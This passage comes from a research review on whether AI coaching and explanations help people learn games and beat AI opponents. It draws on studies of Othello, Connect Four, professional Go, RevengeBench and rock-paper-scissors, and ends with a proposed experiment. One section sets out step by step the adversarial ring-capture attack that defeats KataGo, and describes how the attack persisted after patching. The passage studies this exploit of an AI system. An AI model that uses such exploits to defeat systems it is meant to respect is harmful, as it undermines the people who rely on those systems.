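The result is narrow, though. People used the coach for a single puzzle, and the comparison group practised on the same puzzle without it. One coached puzzle taught people about as much as one uncoached puzzle, but the study didn't test what they would learn from a month of coaching. In Das and Chernova's study, too, the groups did not differ on the first day.

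The coach also gave moves and reasons in whatever mixture people asked for. An average effect near zero could combine a benefit for people who asked for reasons with harm to people who asked for moves.

People who had used the coach felt more successful than their scores justified. After playing the two puzzles on their own, they rated their success at 2.95 out of 7, compared with 2.51 in the other group (p = 0.007), although the groups had played almost equally well.

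The earlier Connect Four study by the same researchers can't show whether coaching helped, because all 139 people in the analysis had used the coach. It can only relate how people used the coach to how well they played afterwards. The 79 people who found at least two of the three best moves on their own had thought aloud in a larger share of their messages than the other 60.

The players who did better later also asked for moves, but they included their own reasoning more often, in 8.6% of their requests on average, compared with 1.4% for the other players. One of these more successful players asked where to place a counter and added that there seemed to be risks on the left of the board.

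### Why thinking aloud may not be the cause

The Othello study tested the same two habits. The table shows each habit's correlation with players' disc counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the players who practiced the habit most always had the most discs, and −1 would mean they always had the fewest.

| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with discs, coach available | Correlation with discs, coach removed |
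|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People who asked for moves tended to do well while they could get them and badly afterwards. Among the 97 people who finished every puzzle, higher scores with the coach went with lower scores without it (a correlation of −0.31). Of the 29 who did well with the coach, 11 did well alone, compared with 45 of the 68 who did badly with it.

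Two players show how much scores with the coach could differ from scores alone. One asked for a move five times in 68 seconds and won with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles, never requested a move, and lost badly with 19 discs. That player complained that the coach was unhelpful but then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study. Li and colleagues picked these players as extreme cases, so they illustrate the pattern but are not additional evidence for it.

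Nobody assigned players to think aloud, so we can't conclude that they should. A player who studies the board carefully will have more thoughts to share and will probably play better later, even if sharing them has no effect. A bored player may ask for moves and also put little effort into the remaining puzzles.

The researchers adjusted for people's first moves, their confidence and their ratings of their own skill, and the link with thinking aloud remained. But those measures are coarse, so adjusting for them leaves most differences in skill in place, and none of them covers patience or interest.

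People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages averaged 1.78 more discs in the later puzzles than the whole group without a coach. This is weak evidence that the coach helped them, because the group without a coach must also have included thoughtful players, and the researchers had no messages to identify them.

Suppose 30% of people in each group are thoughtful and average 30 discs alone, while everyone else averages 28. If the coach teaches nobody anything, both groups average 28.6. But if a researcher compares only the thoughtful people in the coached group with everyone in the other group, the coach seems to add 1.4 discs.

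The label "thinking aloud" also covers several kinds of message. Of 139 such messages analyzed more closely, 39 proposed a move and asked for the coach's opinion, as in "Is a7 good?". The coach was much more likely to name the best move in reply to these than to the other kinds. A player can therefore appear to reason while getting nearly the same help as someone who asks for the answer.

An experiment could settle the question by asking a random half of the coached players to write down a move and a reason before each reply from the coach. If that half later played better alone than the other half, thinking aloud would have caused at least part of the improvement. Li and colleagues rewrote messages experimentally, but they measured only how the coach's replies changed, not what people learned.

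### What Go professionals learned from AI

Experiments with novices last from minutes to days. Professional Go offers evidence over years, because players study with AI at home and then compete without it.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. Win rates would have been useless for this purpose. When professionals play each other, every win is another professional's loss, so their average can't rise even if they all improve. The researchers instead calculated a gap for each move:

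gap = estimated chance of winning after the AI's move − estimated chance of winning after the player's move

The open-source program Leela Zero produced both estimates. A gap of zero means the player's move was as good as the program's choice. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points. Winners had slightly smaller gaps than losers (3.43 against 3.88 in the first 150 moves), which suggests that the measure at least partly reflects how well someone plays.

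Professional players gained access to AI in two stages. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, they could study its moves. From October 2017, they could use Leela Zero and similar programs, which showed several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each one and the predicted replies. Players could also enter their own moves and see how much each one lowered their chance of winning.

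The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's games appeared, but fell clearly after the open programs became available. Nearly all the improvement was in the first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the AI's reasoning, not just its moves.

Many other things could have changed over those years, so the researchers also compared players doing South Korea's compulsory military service with players who weren't. Men serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Players in the army could enter at most one tournament a month and had little time or computing power to study with AI. If AI caused the improvement, players outside the army should have improved more.

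| Period compared with the months before AlphaGo | Extra change in the gap for players outside the army | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's moves available | −0.08 points | 0.13 |
| Open programs available | −0.28 points | 0.09 |

Only the second result is significant. It is fairly good evidence that access to the open programs helped, but players in the army also had less contact with other professionals and fewer serious games. To check for this, the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect of service (estimate 0.08 points, standard error 0.09). The margin of error is about 0.18 points, so lost practice could still explain part of the later difference.

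The comparison between moves and reasoning is weaker. The first estimate has a 95% interval from about −0.34 to +0.19, which includes the effect found for the open programs. If the two estimates were independent, they would differ by only about 1.2 standard errors. This figure is approximate because both estimates use the same earlier months. Still, the data don't clearly show that moves alone taught professionals less.

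Players also had little time to learn from AlphaGo's moves. In May 2017, only five months before Leela Zero appeared, DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself.

Besides showing their reasoning, the open programs let professionals look up a strong move in any position, including those from their own games, as often as they needed. Opening positions come up repeatedly, so players could have improved their first 50 moves by memorising the program's choices. The programs also gave only numbers and sequences of moves, with no reasons in words. The players' improvement is therefore weak evidence that written explanations like those in the chess and Connect Four experiments help.

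Leela Zero was a study tool for the players and was also used to evaluate their moves. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect closer agreement with its choices in openings where several moves are about equally good.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used the Go program KataGo to estimate who would control each point, then placed an extra stone at random and recorded which areas changed together. Their score, called tension, is high when one move can affect the fate of many groups of stones.

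Professionals since 2016 have kept more of the board unsettled than professionals did from 2000 to 2015, and their tension scores are closer to those of strong programs. The researchers conclude that AI helped people give up old habits, such as simplifying a position too early.

The timing only partly supports this. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. The researchers link this early rise to the first programs that chose moves by simulating many possible games, but they have no comparison group of professionals who didn't use those programs. Tension rose further and peaked between 2016 and 2019, which fits both an influence from AlphaGo and its successors and a trend that was already under way.

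Higher tension doesn't mean better play, either. Among amateurs, beginners have the highest tension scores because they start many small fights and leave weak groups everywhere, and the scores fall as players improve. Even in professional games, mistakes become more common as fights build up in the middle of the game. Cerioli and colleagues therefore provide evidence that professionals' style has changed, but not that explanations made them win more.

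### The same question in mathematics and medicine

Randomised studies outside games have found both harm and benefit after AI help ends. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 mathematics students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved students' practice results by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without it by 17%. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found a benefit when they taught medical trainees to recognise lung cancer on scans. In their first experiment, with 336 trainees, some saw AI annotations during a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. They later diagnosed 71.0% of 30 new scans correctly without AI, compared with 67.8% for trainees who had neither the annotations nor later AI help. The difference is about one scan in 30 (95% interval 0.2 to 6.3 percentage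 points). The two studies' results may differ because the mathematics students could copy complete solutions, while the annotations linked each prediction to features that trainees could see for themselves. But trainees in a second experiment could have copied the AI's predictions for the first 15 scans, and they still did better on the next 15 without AI than trainees who had worked alone throughout.

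## Explanations of the opponent itself

Most of the explanations in these experiments describe good play, so they would be just as useful against a different opponent. Few experiments tell people how their AI opponent chooses its moves and then count their wins against it. The collision game with hints about who gives way came close, but its automated agents weren't trying to beat anyone. The nearest evidence comes from AI players that read their opponent's code, from people who had to work out their opponent's habits unaided, and from a Go program that a few people learned to beat.

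### What AI players gain from reading the opponent's code

In the *RevengeBench* tournament, five language models wrote programs to beat 20 fixed targets in four games. All five won most often when they had the target's real code, less often with a reconstruction of it, and least often with only the rules of the game. But the tournament used the targets that models had reconstructed most accurately, so a typical reconstruction would probably help less.

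The strongest model, GPT-5, won nearly as often without the code as with it. The code helped it a lot in the first round, but less as it learned from the results of earlier rounds. Some weaker models barely improved through play, so the code remained useful to them.

The researchers also found that each model gained most from the code against the targets it had struggled to beat, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.81. These correlations overstate the pattern because the gain is the win rate with the code minus the win rate without it, so an unluckily low win rate without the code also makes the gain look larger.

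The tournament can't show how much of this advantage would survive in a description short enough for a person to use.

### What people work out for themselves

*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment in which 218 people each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven programs. Each program followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, and nobody told the players the rule.

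| What the program's next move depended on | Players' win rate |
|---|---|
| Its own or the player's last move (four programs) | 57.9% to 66.5% |
| The result of the last round (two programs) | 41.3% and 39.7% |
| The last result and how the program had last changed its move (one program) | 34.1% |

Guessing wins a third of the rounds, while someone who knew the rule and applied it perfectly would win about 90%. An explanation could therefore raise the win rate by more than 20 percentage points against the simplest programs and more than 50 against the hardest.

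Cross and colleagues tested this idea on an AI player built on the language model GPT-4o. Without help, it succeeded and failed against mostly the same programs as people did. When the researchers described each program's rule in plain words, the AI player won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven programs, all except the one with the most complicated rule.

For the AI player, the hard part was thinking of the right rule. That may also be true of people, and a study could easily test this by giving half the players a one-sentence description of the rule. But a rule with several conditions may be too hard to apply even for a player who has read it, which may have happened with the three-move rule in the Island Game.

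Such a test needs a group without the description, because people also learn about an opponent by playing it. In *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), people played ten games in a row against each of two robot policies, and their scores tended to rise as they played more games against the same policy. They improved less against the policy trained with reinforcement learning than against the hand-designed one.

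### How people learned to beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call an adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights.

Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

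Although it loses to human amateurs, the new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched more than 2,000 times as much before each move.

The method has three steps:

1. Build a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
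3. Make sure of capturing the ring before KataGo defends it.

The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revised the estimate only one move before it lost the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the method from records of the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, then the strongest available on the Go server KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the same kind of attack against several top Go programs.

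Pelrine started from examples of the weakness rather than a written explanation, and had the skill to turn them into a plan. Examples also did best in the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues, where 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal from four options. They were right 53% of the time after seeing a video of the agent in a similar situation, but only 22.5% of the time after seeing a picture that highlighted what had influenced its next move. The tasks are very different, but a designer explaining an opponent should consider showing recorded games as well as text.

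The weakness has been hard to remove. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary then won less and less often, and it lost all 50 games in one test against a network released in May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues gave the adversary about 50% more training, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using a stronger search. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. These games were between programs, so they don't show whether a person who had learned the original method could still win.

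### Why the Go case gives no average effect

Even top professionals normally can't beat these programs, so Pelrine almost certainly won because he knew the weakness. His wins show that a person can learn an opponent's flaw and use it to win.

Pelrine's success doesn't show how much the same knowledge would help other people. Suppose 100 strong amateurs studied the same records. If all of them learned the method as well as Pelrine did, their average win rate would rise from about zero to over 90%. If only five did, it would rise to about 5%. Pelrine's success is compatible with either result. We also can't work out the success rate from the people who went on to beat other programs, because nobody counted those who tried and failed.

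The case also can't show how much the records contributed compared with Pelrine's skill and hours of study. To measure that, researchers would need to recruit players of similar strength, give the records to a random half of them, and have everyone play the same program after the same amount of preparation.

### From understanding an agent to beating it

For an explanation of an opponent to produce a win, the player must understand how the opponent chooses its moves, predict what it will do in the current position, find a move that exploits that, and then play well enough to finish the game. Most experiments on explaining agents test only understanding or prediction.

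Understanding an agent doesn't guarantee being able to predict what it will do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people studied an agent that repeatedly chose which of four targets to attack in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the board that most affect the agent's calculations. Another saw bars that split the agent's predicted score into parts, such as points for damaging enemy forts. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

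People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent's reasoning significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), but no group got better at predicting the agent's choices over 14 decisions. When a choice was counterintuitive, all four groups did no better than guessing. In three other positions, the people who saw both kinds were the least accurate, and some complained that they had too much to take in.

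Eight people in the study, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a real flaw in the agent's predictions. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. But it still appeared to avoid friendly units whenever it had a choice. Knowing about such a flaw doesn't help a player unless the flaw also leads the agent to make worse moves.

Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, found a similar split. Their 69 participants watched two programs play a larger version of tic-tac-toe, in which four in a row wins. About half saw the original explanations of one program's moves, and the rest saw a redesign that added exact winning chances and a list of the program's five top-rated moves from its previous turn.

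The redesign raised scores for understanding the program from 109 to 129, but the evidence is weak (one-sided p = 0.049, or about 0.10 two-sided). Predictions may have become slightly less accurate (p = 0.09). One likely reason is that people picked moves from the list after the position had changed. In one position, 20 of 34 people who saw the original explanations predicted the right move, compared with 8 of 35 who saw the redesign.

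People with the redesign were also more likely to notice that the program ignored its opponent's moves. That sounds like a weakness a player could exploit, for example by setting up a threat that the program would fail to block. The participants only watched, so the study can't show whether they could have exploited it.

Knowing what an agent is trying to do may not be enough to judge how well it will do it. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) explained three Pacman agents with counterfactual pictures, which show how a scene would have to change for the agent to move differently. For example, if the agent takes a detour but would go straight in a picture without the ghost, the viewer can infer that it was avoiding the ghost.

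People who saw these pictures identified what mattered to an average of 1.65 of the three agents, compared with 0.8 for people who saw no counterfactuals. But they were no better at predicting which agent would score more points or survive longer, and no more satisfied.

The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people in the group with the new pictures and nobody from the group without counterfactuals. One reason was never looking at the pictures, which could apply only to people who had them. The exclusions probably don't explain the whole improvement, because that group's average would still have been about 1.27 if all seven had scored zero.

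A Diplomacy study came closest to testing whether people can use predictions about opponents to choose better moves. In Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, 23 players compared two sets of moves in each of three positions. Before and after seeing an explanation, they rated how willing they were to choose each set. When the explanation showed the other players' most likely moves, people became more willing to choose the better set in 57% of cases and less willing in 17%.

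"Better" here means better according to the program's own estimates, and nobody played the positions out. The study also had no group that gave both ratings without seeing an explanation, so some people may have changed their minds just from taking a second look. Players' ratings of their own understanding are also poor evidence of what they could do in a game.

### Perfect opponents and changing opponents

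Some opponents, such as a program that chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, have no weakness to explain, so even reading their code wouldn't help players win. In larger games, explaining a weakness can add little if players rarely get to exploit it. Suppose they can exploit it in a fifth of their games, and doing so raises their chance of winning those games from 45% to 90%. Their overall win rate would rise by only 9 percentage points.

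A program can also have a weakness that nobody has found yet. KataGo had been public for years before Wang and colleagues attacked it, and they knew of no earlier use of the weaknesses they exploited. An explanation based on KataGo's own evaluations would have hidden the problem, because those evaluations showed KataGo winning until just before it lost the ring. An accurate account of a program's calculations can therefore repeat its mistakes. Someone has to find the weakness by testing the program before anyone can explain it.

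Other opponents may change because their developers repair a known weakness, as KataGo's developers tried to do, or because the program adjusts to its opponent during a match. An outdated explanation can be worse than none. Suppose a program plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. A player who knows this can always choose paper and score 62.5% on average, counting draws as half. If the program then switches to scissors every time, that player scores zero until they notice the change, while someone choosing at random still averages 50%.

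The targets in *RevengeBench* never changed in response to the challengers, so its results apply only to fixed opponents. A fixed opponent is still the right place to start studies with people, because people who can't use a correct explanation against a program that never changes are unlikely to do better against one that adapts.

### Crossing the explanation with the opponent

The Connect Four agent from the opening example never blocks a diagonal of three when the fourth square is in an edge column. It would suit an experiment with people, in which the researcher makes a second version that does block these diagonals. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a similar pair of agents, one normal and one flawed. Participants said which agent was malfunctioning, and how, both before and after seeing explanations.

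The repaired version will be harder to beat, so the researcher makes it play an occasional random move. A pilot sets how often, so that people without help beat both versions about equally often. Each participant then plays only one version and gets one of three kinds of help:

- **A note on the flaw:** "This program does not block a diagonal of three if the fourth square is in an edge column."
- **An irrelevant note:** "This program compares the columns from left to right before it chooses where to play." This has to be true of both versions.
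- **No note.**

The note about the flaw is false for the repaired version, so the researcher should warn everyone beforehand that a note may describe an older program. These invented win rates illustrate what different hypotheses predict.

| Hypothesis | Flawed: flaw note | Flawed: irrelevant note | Flawed: no note | Repaired: flaw note | Repaired: irrelevant note | Repaired: no note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
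| Notes have no effect | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Knowing the flaw helps | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Knowing the flaw helps, but an outdated note does harm | 60% | 40% | 40% | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Any note makes people try harder | 46% | 46% | 40% | 46% | 46% | 40% |
| The flaw note teaches people to use diagonals | 48% | 40% | 40% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The main result is how much more the flaw note helps against the flawed version than against the repaired one, with the irrelevant note as the baseline:

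(flaw note − irrelevant note, flawed version) − (flaw note − irrelevant note, repaired version)

If knowing the flaw helps, the gap is 60 − 40 = 20 points against the flawed version and zero against the repaired one, so the difference between the gaps is 20 points. That difference is zero if notes do nothing, if any note makes people try harder, or if the note teaches a general skill.

The formula can also give a positive result when the note is useless against the flawed version and harmful against the repaired one. The researcher should therefore check that the note raises the win rate against the flawed version before claiming that knowing the flaw helps. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a 20-point result takes about 48 people per group, or 288 in all, if each person plays 18 games and there is no pre-test.

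The note's advantage may also shrink over the games, because people without a note may discover the flaw for themselves, much as GPT-5 seems to have made up for not having the code. An average over all 18 games would not show that the note helped a lot in the first few and little in the last.

Before recruiting players, the researcher should have a simple program play the flawed version, both with and without exploiting the flaw. If the program gains little from exploiting it, the flaw is too rare or too minor to be worth explaining. During the experiment, the researcher should record how often each player builds the right kind of diagonal. After the last game, all players should predict the opponent's reply in a few positions, some of which involve the flaw. If players who received the note predict these replies correctly but rarely build the diagonal, they understood the explanation but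 couldn't apply it. If they can't predict the replies, the note needs rewriting.
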